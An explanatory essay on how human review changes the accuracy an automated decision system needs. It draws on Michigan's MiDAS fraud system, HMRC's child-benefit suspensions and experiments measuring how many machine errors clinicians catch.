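# How human oversight affects the accuracy that automated AI decisions need

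## What it means for an AI decision to be accurate, reviewed or automatic

Many ethicists, engineers and regulators hold that an AI system should be more accurate if its outputs take effect without a human check than if a person reviews them first, and that the required accuracy should rise with the harm an error can do. If an email filter wrongly sends a newsletter to the spam folder, the recipient loses a few seconds searching for it. A family whose benefits are wrongly stopped by a system without human review loses income until they work out what happened and prove their case.

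### Two kinds of error

Suppose a system decides which cases to act on and which to leave alone. Its accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. A false positive is a case where the system acts but should not have, such as stopping an eligible family's benefit payments. A false negative is a case where it should have acted but did not, such as failing to stop payments to someone who moved abroad years ago. These errors are rarely equally harmful, but accuracy gives them equal weight.

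Accuracy is most misleading when the condition being tested for is rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app said to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Nearly all moles are harmless, so a program that labels every mole harmless could score about as well and never find a cancer. In an illustrative sample of 100,000 moles, 200 of them melanomas, that program can be compared with a detector that finds 90% of the melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless moles.

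| | Calls every mole harmless | Flags suspicious moles |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (of 200) | 0 | 180 |
| Harmless moles flagged (of 99,800) | 0 | 4,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | none to count | 3.5% |

The detector that saves lives has the lower accuracy. It also sends 4,990 people to a doctor unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless appointment, which is a moral and medical judgement.

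The Associated Press headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite for the app used the 99.8% figure for "ruling out cancer". That sounds like a narrower measure, the share of all-clears that are correct. The program that calls every mole harmless also scores 99.8% on this measure, since 99,800 of its 100,000 all-clears are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in detecting fraud and predicting reoffending, since most people do not commit fraud.

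### Acceptance threshold and cut-off

Many automated decision systems give each case a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the system acts. Lowering the cut-off on a melanoma detector finds more cancers but also flags more harmless moles. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, gives the example of Suade Labs, whose software prepares regulatory reports for financial institutions. Suade tuned its model to produce false positives rather than false negatives. It then learned from its users that some of them preferred false negatives, so it kept a person involved who could retune the model for each user.

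A cut-off is applied to each case, whereas an acceptance threshold is the minimum measured performance a system must reach before anyone may use it for a given purpose. A hospital might require a detector to find 95% of the melanomas in a test set and flag no more than one harmless mole in ten. The detector in the table fails because it finds only 90%. With a lower cut-off, the same detector might find 190 of the 200 melanomas without retraining, and it would then pass as long as its false alarms stayed at or below 9,980. The claim that unreviewed systems need more accuracy is about acceptance thresholds.

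The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system is accurate enough means choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what threshold to set. They imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a dermatologist only if a general practitioner spots something. An AI system would have to outperform the dermatologists to replace the yearly examinations, but a less accurate one could be good enough to supplement the general practitioners.

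### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) broadly defines *human oversight* as supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or what results from it. Most writers describe the forms of oversight by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Let Me Take Over* that the word may come from control theory, where a system keeps measuring and adjusting its own state. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for jobs that have little in common, because it now combines three traditions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): aviation, where the operator must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's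 responses become training data.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

- With a **human in the loop**, nothing happens. A person must approve each output before it takes effect, like a doctor who reads the diagnoses an AI system suggests and then makes the diagnosis. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate.
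- With a **human on the loop**, the output goes ahead. The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Here the comparison is to a switch. Some documents, the Singapore framework among them, also call this "over the loop".
- With a **human out of the loop**, the system executes its decisions and nobody has the option to override them. PDPC gives the example of a shop's automatic product recommendations.

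One machine can work in all these ways at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when its driver confirms, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct it. Someone may still be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand, which amounts to choosing its cut-off. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight, and it affects all future braking but cannot stop a mistaken braking as it happens. Singapore's newer framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), launched in January 2026, relies partly on limits set in advance. It has organisations set bounds on an agent's powers and ensure human accountability at critical points, according to the Human Resources Online article *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

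People can also review decisions afterwards, as when an auditor reads the day's log or a team checks a sample each week. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* predicts that it will become more common because it scales better than live supervision. The auditor can correct the system's later behaviour, but the decisions in the log have already reached the people they concern. Reviewers can still stop a bad decision hours after the system makes it if it has not yet been released, as when staff check a batch overnight and release it in the morning.

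An appeal is another kind of review after the fact, and the affected person has to start it. Methnani and colleagues treat the ability to contest a decision as part of human control, and note that European data protection law protects it. An appeal can reverse a decision and win compensation, but it comes after the harm has begun and helps only those who learn of the decision and manage to challenge it. An *unreviewed decision* is therefore an output that takes effect before anyone can stop it, even if a tribunal later overturns it.

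What counts as "the decision" can be unclear. A credit agency may produce only a score and leave the lending decision to a bank. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux discuss, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can already be an automated decision.

### Why nobody can step in

"No human can intervene" can describe at least four situations. In the most familiar, a decision must be made too quickly for a person to approve it, as in emergency braking. The PDPC also considers it unfeasible to keep a human in the loop in high-speed financial trading.

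The volume of decisions can also make it impractical for people to review each one. Grab, a ride-hailing company in Singapore, told PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each review took half a minute, Grab would need over 2,500 reviewers working at all times. It chose not to involve people in individual allocations, partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone, but it still reviews the model as a whole.

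HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, recently began suspending Child Benefit payments before a human check that used to come first. It matched claims against airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that in the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check cleared 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on. It judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. Of the matches it investigated, 38% proved ineligible, while 59% were eligible or were cleared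 by the payroll check. The false positives included people who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border from Ireland. *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* (The Detail) reported on a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

This was data matching, which the National Audit Office does not describe as AI. The National Audit Office concludes that dropping the payroll check raised the chance of suspending eligible people, and that HMRC did so without formally assessing the risk. HMRC kept some other early checks, and we cannot attribute every wrong suspension to the missing one. In the pilot, 46% of claimants were eligible on the same measure, and the rollout searched five years of travel instead of one.

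Sometimes a system's design gives officials no opportunity to make a decision. From April 2022, Australian law required officials to use discretion before cancelling a jobseeker's income support. The computer system kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure to comply, according to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*. Wong and Mitchell, in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, put the number of people affected at 964 by July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* separately lists 45 automated cancellations under another provision. In each of the 964 cases, an officer made the entry that triggered the cancellation, but nobody considered whether to cancel the payment, although the law required it.

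Emergency braking has to be automatic because a collision happens too fast for a human to approve the braking, but HMRC chose to leave out the payroll check. It reversed that choice in March 2026, when it restarted the scheme with an upfront check and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything. When an organisation reports that human review is impossible, it is therefore worth checking whether review is merely expensive.

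### Criticality

*Criticality* is how bad the consequences of an error are, based on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. It excludes how likely the error is, because a system that fails very rarely can still do terrible damage when it does. PDPC plots the severity of harm against its probability in a grid. An online shop's grocery recommendations fall in the low-severity half however often they are wrong, so PDPC sees no need to involve a person. In a note, PDPC adds that organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether the affected person has any recourse.

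People can easily overlook scale when performance is given as a percentage. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) observes that a model that misses only 1% performs phenomenally well but may still harm hundreds or thousands of people. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit in the UK, so an error in 1% of those cases would affect 69,000 families. Dent asks developers whether human input could compensate for the misses.

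Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. HMRC could restore a suspended payment, and by the end of December 2025 it had completed 93% of its enquiries into claims that proved eligible. The rest were still open two months or more after they began, and back pay does not undo the effects of weeks without the money. The contrast is often sharper in software, where an agent can easily redraft a file but may be unable to recover a deleted database. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends requiring human approval at the irreversible step rather than at routine ones. In the public collection of agent workflows it examines, 36% include such approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial, external or on live systems.

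The framework in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) bases the form of oversight on risk, with a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the looser oversight of a human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry described gradually reducing human involvement as confidence in the system grows.

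People disagree about how accurate an AI system must be before it can make decisions without human review. Some hold that a system without review needs a higher acceptance threshold than one with it, and that the gap should widen as criticality rises. Others think it is enough for the system to match the people who do the work now. Sceptics about review reply that people catch too few machine errors to justify a lower threshold, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of one, without adequate checking. Still others hold that certain decisions need a person at any level of accuracy. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence project in which national law already requires this for lethal force.

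## How removing the reviewer changes the harm an error does

The argument for a higher acceptance threshold starts with what happens after the system makes an error. For example, a woman might earn $1,040 a week for the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then be laid off and draw $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports her pay to the state as a single total of $5,200. If a program spreads that total evenly over the quarter, it will calculate that she earned $400 every week, including the eight weeks in which she reported no earnings, and flag her for fraud.

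Suppose an examiner has to approve the finding before it takes effect. The examiner can ask the worker's employer which weeks she worked, and the answer clears her. The agency loses some staff time, and the worker may never hear about the error.

Now suppose nobody has to approve it. The program posts a questionnaire to her online benefits account, which she no longer checks because she has found a new job. After ten days without a reply, it records that she committed fraud. The state asks for the whole $2,400 back and adds a penalty of four times that amount, so she owes $12,000 before interest. She has 30 days to appeal, but she doesn't find out about the decision until the next spring, when her tax refund doesn't arrive.

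The woman is invented, but the rules come from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to find and punish unemployment fraud from October 2013 to August 2015.

### How much a reviewer is worth

A reviewer stops some of the machine's errors and also spoils some of its correct outputs. Let *e* be the machine's error rate and *s* the average harm one error does. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects before they take effect. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer misses 1 − *d* of those. It is right in the remaining 1 − *e*, and the reviewer spoils a share *w* of those. The expected harm per case is therefore:

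- with review: *s* × [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*]
- without review: *s* × *e*

An unreviewed system does no more harm than a reviewed one only if its own error rate is at most *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The table shows this limit for 100,000 cases, assuming the machine errs 5% of the time and the reviewer turns 0.5% of its correct outputs into errors. All the figures are illustrative.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 10% | Reviewer catches 60% |
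|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the machine makes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 0 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Errors that take effect | 5,000 | 4,975 | 2,475 |
| Error rate an unreviewed system must match | – | 4.975% | 2.475% |

To match the machine with the better reviewer, an unreviewed replacement must make about half as many errors as the machine alone, or at most about 2.5% of the time. With the worse reviewer, the replacement can err 4.975% of the time, because that reviewer catches almost no errors. The accuracy an unreviewed system needs therefore depends largely on how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

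Review lowers the number of errors only if *d*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, is greater than *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*, where *w* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils and *e* is the machine's error rate. In the example, this threshold is 9.5%, which the worse reviewer barely exceeds. If the machine erred only 1% of the time and the reviewer still spoiled 0.5% of its correct outputs, the reviewer would have to catch 49.5% of the errors to keep the total from rising. A careless reviewer can therefore easily make the results worse as machines improve.

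The harm per error, *s*, appears on both sides and cancels out, so the formula gives the accuracy an unreviewed system needs to match a reviewed one, whatever the stakes. The formula can't determine whether either system is good enough, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate.

Using one value of *s* also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are as harmful as the machine's, but in fraud detection they are often less harmful. Suppose all the machine's errors are false accusations, all the reviewer's are missed frauds, and a false accusation does five times as much harm as a missed fraud. The reviewer who catches only 10% of the machine's errors then reduces total harm by about 8%, compared with 0.5% when the two mistakes count equally.

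### What happened in Michigan

MiDAS cost over $44 million. According to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, one aim was to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Michigan let the software decide many cases alone, although a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested that it only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Under CSG's proposal, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, so agreeing would have been easier.

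The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Like HMRC's travel matching, it compared records and applied fixed rules. Certain multiple-choice answers on the questionnaire led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information, because the software had no way to assess intent. If intercepted tax refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

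Brian Russell, an electrician, had much the same experience as the woman in the example. In 2014, MiDAS calculated that the state had overpaid him by $4,300, and with penalties and interest the state charged him about $22,000. It took more than $10,000 of his tax refunds, and he learned of the fraud finding only when the first refund disappeared. He cut back on medical care for his diabetes and lived for a time in a friend's basement. The state had not reviewed his case when Michigan Engineering published his story in *Built by humans. Ruled by computers*, so we can't count it as a confirmed error.

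By August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked all 62,784 fraud penalties from the period that claimants had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS had decided 40,195 of the cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of them. In the other 22,589, an investigator had become involved after MiDAS started the process, and the agency reversed 44%.

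A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the person a fraudster, though the person might still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they had no right to but hadn't intended to cheat. Someone in the position of the woman above would then owe $2,400 instead of $12,000.

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review of cases the computer had decided alone. The agency rechecked 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It had not yet finished reviewing the other computer-only cases or most of the cases that involved staff. The reversal rate for the remaining computer-only cases turned out to be lower, at about 74% if the first batch all belongs to the final total of 40,195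 computer-only cases. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* both apply the 93% to the whole system. That would mean over 58,000 wrong findings across all 62,784 cases, but the agency reversed 43,928, or about 70%.

### Why 85% and 44% do not give a catch rate

The share of wrong findings was 44% in cases with human involvement and 85% in cases without it, but the data can't show that human involvement caused the difference or give a catch rate, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. The cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who could be reached may have differed from people whose questionnaires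 went to an old address. Investigators may also have received cases where fraud was already more likely.

Even random assignment would not have revealed what share of errors investigators caught, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator cleared a flagged claimant, her case would not be among the 22,589, so the review left out the errors that investigators caught.

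The 44% error rate among findings that stood after staff became involved does show that review did not fix a bad system. The main reason is that the staff and the software made the same mistake. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the Michigan agency published partway through the recheck, gives the reasons for reversing 6,872 staff-involved findings. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over the quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. An examiner who follows the same averaging rule as the software will not catch the errors that the rule causes.

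Staff could also make fraud findings, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, including the rule that failing to respond meant fraud. CSG had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because doing so seemed too punitive. Staff with that reluctance might have caught some of the errors.

"Human involvement" could also mean very little. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued. But according to the computer log, an automatic batch process ran through all the closing steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear at nearly every step in the log. After the post returned one of her notices as undeliverable, she gave the agency a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again before the agency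 issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and gave them all to trained staff. A lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that individuals were now applying many of the same abusive standards. He represented one side in a lawsuit, but his complaint fits the agency's own explanation of the reversals.

### What the formula leaves out

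A system with a 5% error rate might make unrelated slips in one case out of twenty, or it might be wrong about everyone with irregular working hours and right about everyone else. The formula gives both systems the same expected harm, but the second system's errors fall on the same kind of person each time and continue until someone changes the rule. MiDAS could also apply its rules to old claims. An employee entered the answers that one claimant, Hyon Pak, had given on questionnaires more than two years earlier and opened cases against him. About four hours later, MiDAS closed the cases with findings of fraud.

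Repetition also makes a reviewer more useful than the catch rate alone would show, because someone who sees the same mistake a third time can ask for the rule to be corrected. This eventually happened in Michigan, where the agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the same federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. One instruction stopped the automatic findings for everybody, which would be harder to do if hundreds of examiners were each making different mistakes.

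The warning came late, however. Government Technology reported that by the spring and early summer of 2014, claimants were showing appeal judges records that disproved the accusations against them. They had already sent these records to the agency, but nobody had considered them before the fraud findings went out. MiDAS continued to issue automatic findings for more than a year. On average, each month of delay added about 1,800 computer-only findings that went unappealed, roughly 1,500 of which the agency later reversed.

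How much a system's speed matters therefore depends on how quickly people notice a fault. A system that makes ten decisions a week can have a serious flaw for months and hurt few people. The formula counts harm per case and has no term for time. It also leaves out the harm that review does by delaying correct decisions, as when a benefit payment arrives two weeks late because it was waiting for approval.

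The catch rate also differs from the reviewer's general accuracy. A person who judges 95% of ordinary cases correctly may catch far fewer than 95% of the machine's errors, because the cases that confuse the machine are often hard for people too. For example, neither a machine nor a person can tell from an employer's quarterly total which weeks somebody worked. In 15% of the reversals of staff-involved findings in Michigan, new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant changed the outcome. A reviewer who can gather more evidence may therefore catch errors that a reviewer who only rereads the same file would confirm.

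### Appeal as late oversight

The claimant is sometimes the first person to examine an automated decision. If a share *a* of the people a system has wronged win an appeal, and winning removes a share *r* of the harm, the average harm per error falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *ar*). For example, if 7% of these people win and winning removes 80% of the harm, appeals remove only 5.6% of the total harm.

The 7% is close to the appeal rate in Michigan. Of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, 4,955 were resolved on appeal and 62,784 were not appealed. Yet in the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them, including those that did not involve fraud.

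Appeal rates can also be low outside Michigan and where decisions aren't automated. UMR, which administers employers' health plans, reviews requests for some treatments before it agrees to cover them. In 2025 it refused 728 requests in full and 301 in part for one group of plans in Tennessee, according to UMR's *Utilization review statistics for commercial Non-Erisa ASO self-insured employer groups*. People appealed 56 times, and UMR overturned 28 decisions. The original decisions took under three days on average, and the appeals took about 19. UMR does not describe these decisions as automated, and we can't tell how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

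The District Court found that many people in Michigan learned of the charges only after the 30 days to appeal had passed, because of errors in notifying them. The notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Several of the agency's letters to Mendyk came back undelivered, and over two years it took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. She had moved and had not updated her address as the rules required, and she admitted misreporting her wages, though she said it was by mistake.

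A federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the process in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). The court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had each received notices and had several levels of appeal available, and that the state took nothing from them until months or years after the fraud findings. It held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune because no clearly established law forbade such a procedure, and it left open whether the forms violated the Constitution. On this view, the appeal window let people challenge errors before they were harmed, at least if they knew about it. A reviewer inside the agency could have protected people who didn't open their mail.

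Later corrections repaired some of the harm. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as reported in the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017), and said it would refund $20.8 million. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds left out late-payment charges and court costs, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). By then, some consequences had spread well beyond the agency. One bankruptcy lawyer had as many as 30 cases involving debts to the agency in 2015, compared with at most one a year before MiDAS, according to The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). Carr reports that people lost homes and vehicles and still fail credit checks. Kohl, who has represented claimants, writes that the agency kept collecting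 from people who had missed the deadline because it regarded those findings as final.

A class action that began in 2015 ended in a $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced seven years later. The court gave final approval in January 2024, with payments to follow within months, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan, in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, that every member would get back more than they had lost. But the class had only about 3,000 members, while the agency put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Many of the others had never paid anything, but some were excluded because the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the case could include only people from whom the state first collected money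 on or after March 9, 2015.

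## How many machine errors human reviewers catch

Experiments can measure what share of a machine's errors reviewers catch, because the researchers decide which of its answers are wrong. In three medical experiments, reviewers caught between 20% and 83% of the errors, and they also rejected many correct answers. Michigan's records can't show what share of the software's errors its investigators caught.

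### A heart-sound system that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. An AI system suggested an answer for each recording. The researchers told the participants that the system had scored 96% in testing, but had edited its suggestions by hand. Nine of the first ten suggestions were right, then six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

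The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The system's last ten suggestions were all wrong, so participants caught 58% of those errors. With only two possible answers, someone guessing at random would have caught 50%.

On the first ten recordings, the system made one mistake, and the participants checking it made nearly two on average. Depending on how often they caught its mistake, they must have changed between 10% and 21% of its correct suggestions to wrong answers.

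Few of the 48 participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last ten cases, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. But on the last ten recordings, this group got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the suggestion first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment. From the eleventh recording onwards, these were more accurate than their final ones, because some participants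 gave up a right answer after seeing the system's.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the system, because their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This was partly reasonable, since a doctor who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 96% of the time. But nobody had told them that the system was no longer 96% accurate.

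We can't apply the 58% directly to a hospital. The participants couldn't examine a patient or see vital signs, which probably made errors harder to catch. But they weren't tired or rushed, and many real faults are subtler than a system that gets everything wrong.

### Catch rates in other experiments

Reviewers did much better in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians each treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin stood in for the patients. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation that the researchers had made up. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones.

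The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. In some cases the nurse followed a script and argued for the unsafe dose, but only two physicians, both junior, changed their minds.

These physicians also judged each case before they saw the AI's answer, so that step can't explain why they did better than the heart-sound group. The errors were probably easier to see, because Festor and colleagues defined an unsafe dose as one that was far too high or far too low. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the catch rate. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients, which gave more reason for suspicion than a score of 96%. Eye-tracking glasses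 showed that physicians looked more at the AI's screen when the dose was unsafe, but not more at its explanations or at the patient's chart.

The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. Rejecting a safe dose isn't necessarily a wrongful override, because the physician may well give another safe one, but the rejections would still slow review. If a real system gave one unsafe recommendation in a hundred, these physicians would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one.

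Experience seems to help when errors are harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in 20% of cases and very experienced ones in 45.5%.

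| | Machine errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | 58% (last ten recordings) | 10–21% (first ten recordings) |
| Intensive-care doses | 83% | 29% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 45.5% | 17.7% |

With 30% of the suggestions wrong, these figures imply that the inexperienced readers got about 38% of the ratings wrong, which is worse than accepting every suggestion. The very experienced readers got about 29% wrong, which is only slightly better than accepting every suggestion.

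Studies of language models also suggest that people miss machine errors, but they don't give a catch rate. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its baseline.

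A trial with real patients gave less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot, but the comparison can't show whether they checked its assessments carefully or ignored them.

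People can also be too reluctant to accept correct AI decisions. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged all the severe cases correctly, but the cardiologists improved only slightly with its help. Most of their errors were in a less obvious form of the disease. If they had been reviewing the AI's decisions, they would have overruled many correct ones.

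Schlicker and colleagues note that their results resemble those of a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI teams by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People working with a reliable system were less accurate than the system alone, and those working with an unreliable system were less accurate than they were without it.

### Why people miss machine errors

Anchoring affects only answers that the reviewer sees, but automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they accept a wrong output, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If a fraud system sends an examiner only the cases it flags, the examiner can correct false positives but can't catch false negatives.

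Reviewers also pay less attention when a machine is nearly always right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant with reliable automation and more vigilant again when its reliability varied. This is a reason to distrust the catch rates in the table. About a third of the suggestions in the intensive-care and mammography experiments were wrong, as were all of those in the last part of the heart-sound experiment. The same people might catch a smaller share of errors if they saw only one a month.

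Reviewers miss more errors when they have too many outputs to check. Suppose 20 reviewers each have seven hours a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. They can check 1,400 outputs a day. If the system produces 2,800, they must either skip half of them or spend only three minutes on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

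An overloaded organisation may not notice when its reviewers start missing more errors, because it mostly sees the errors they catch. The number of reported errors can then fall, and the machine can appear to be improving. Hiring helps for a while, but Naito calculates that if the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff offsets only 2.6 years of growth. His argument covers organisations like patent offices, where anyone can submit more work, and he excludes hospitals that control their own caseload.

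Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to spot errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who gain skill when they work on cases the AI gets wrong and lose skill when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill steady, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 99% when it errs 1% of the time. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten.

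These figures come from a model and depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers people who learn from checking correct answers. If a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the shares in the example become 65% and 66%. People would still need a lot of practice, but the amount would hardly depend on the AI's accuracy.

### Paying people to stay alert

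Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that paying reviewers to stay attentive becomes more expensive for an employer as the AI improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work.

Suppose that checking a case takes a dollar's worth of effort and always reveals any error, and that the employer pays reviewers a fixed amount for each correct result. A reviewer who approves everything still gets paid whenever the machine is right. Checking earns extra money only when the machine is wrong, so it's worthwhile only if the payment times the machine's error rate exceeds a dollar. The employer must therefore pay more than $10 per correct result if the machine errs 10% of the time, more than $100 if it errs 1% of the time, and more than $1,000 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

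Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that cleverer payment schemes don't remove the problem. Spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy still reward people for results that the machine mostly produces by itself. These schemes may slow the rise in the required payment, but it still grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero.

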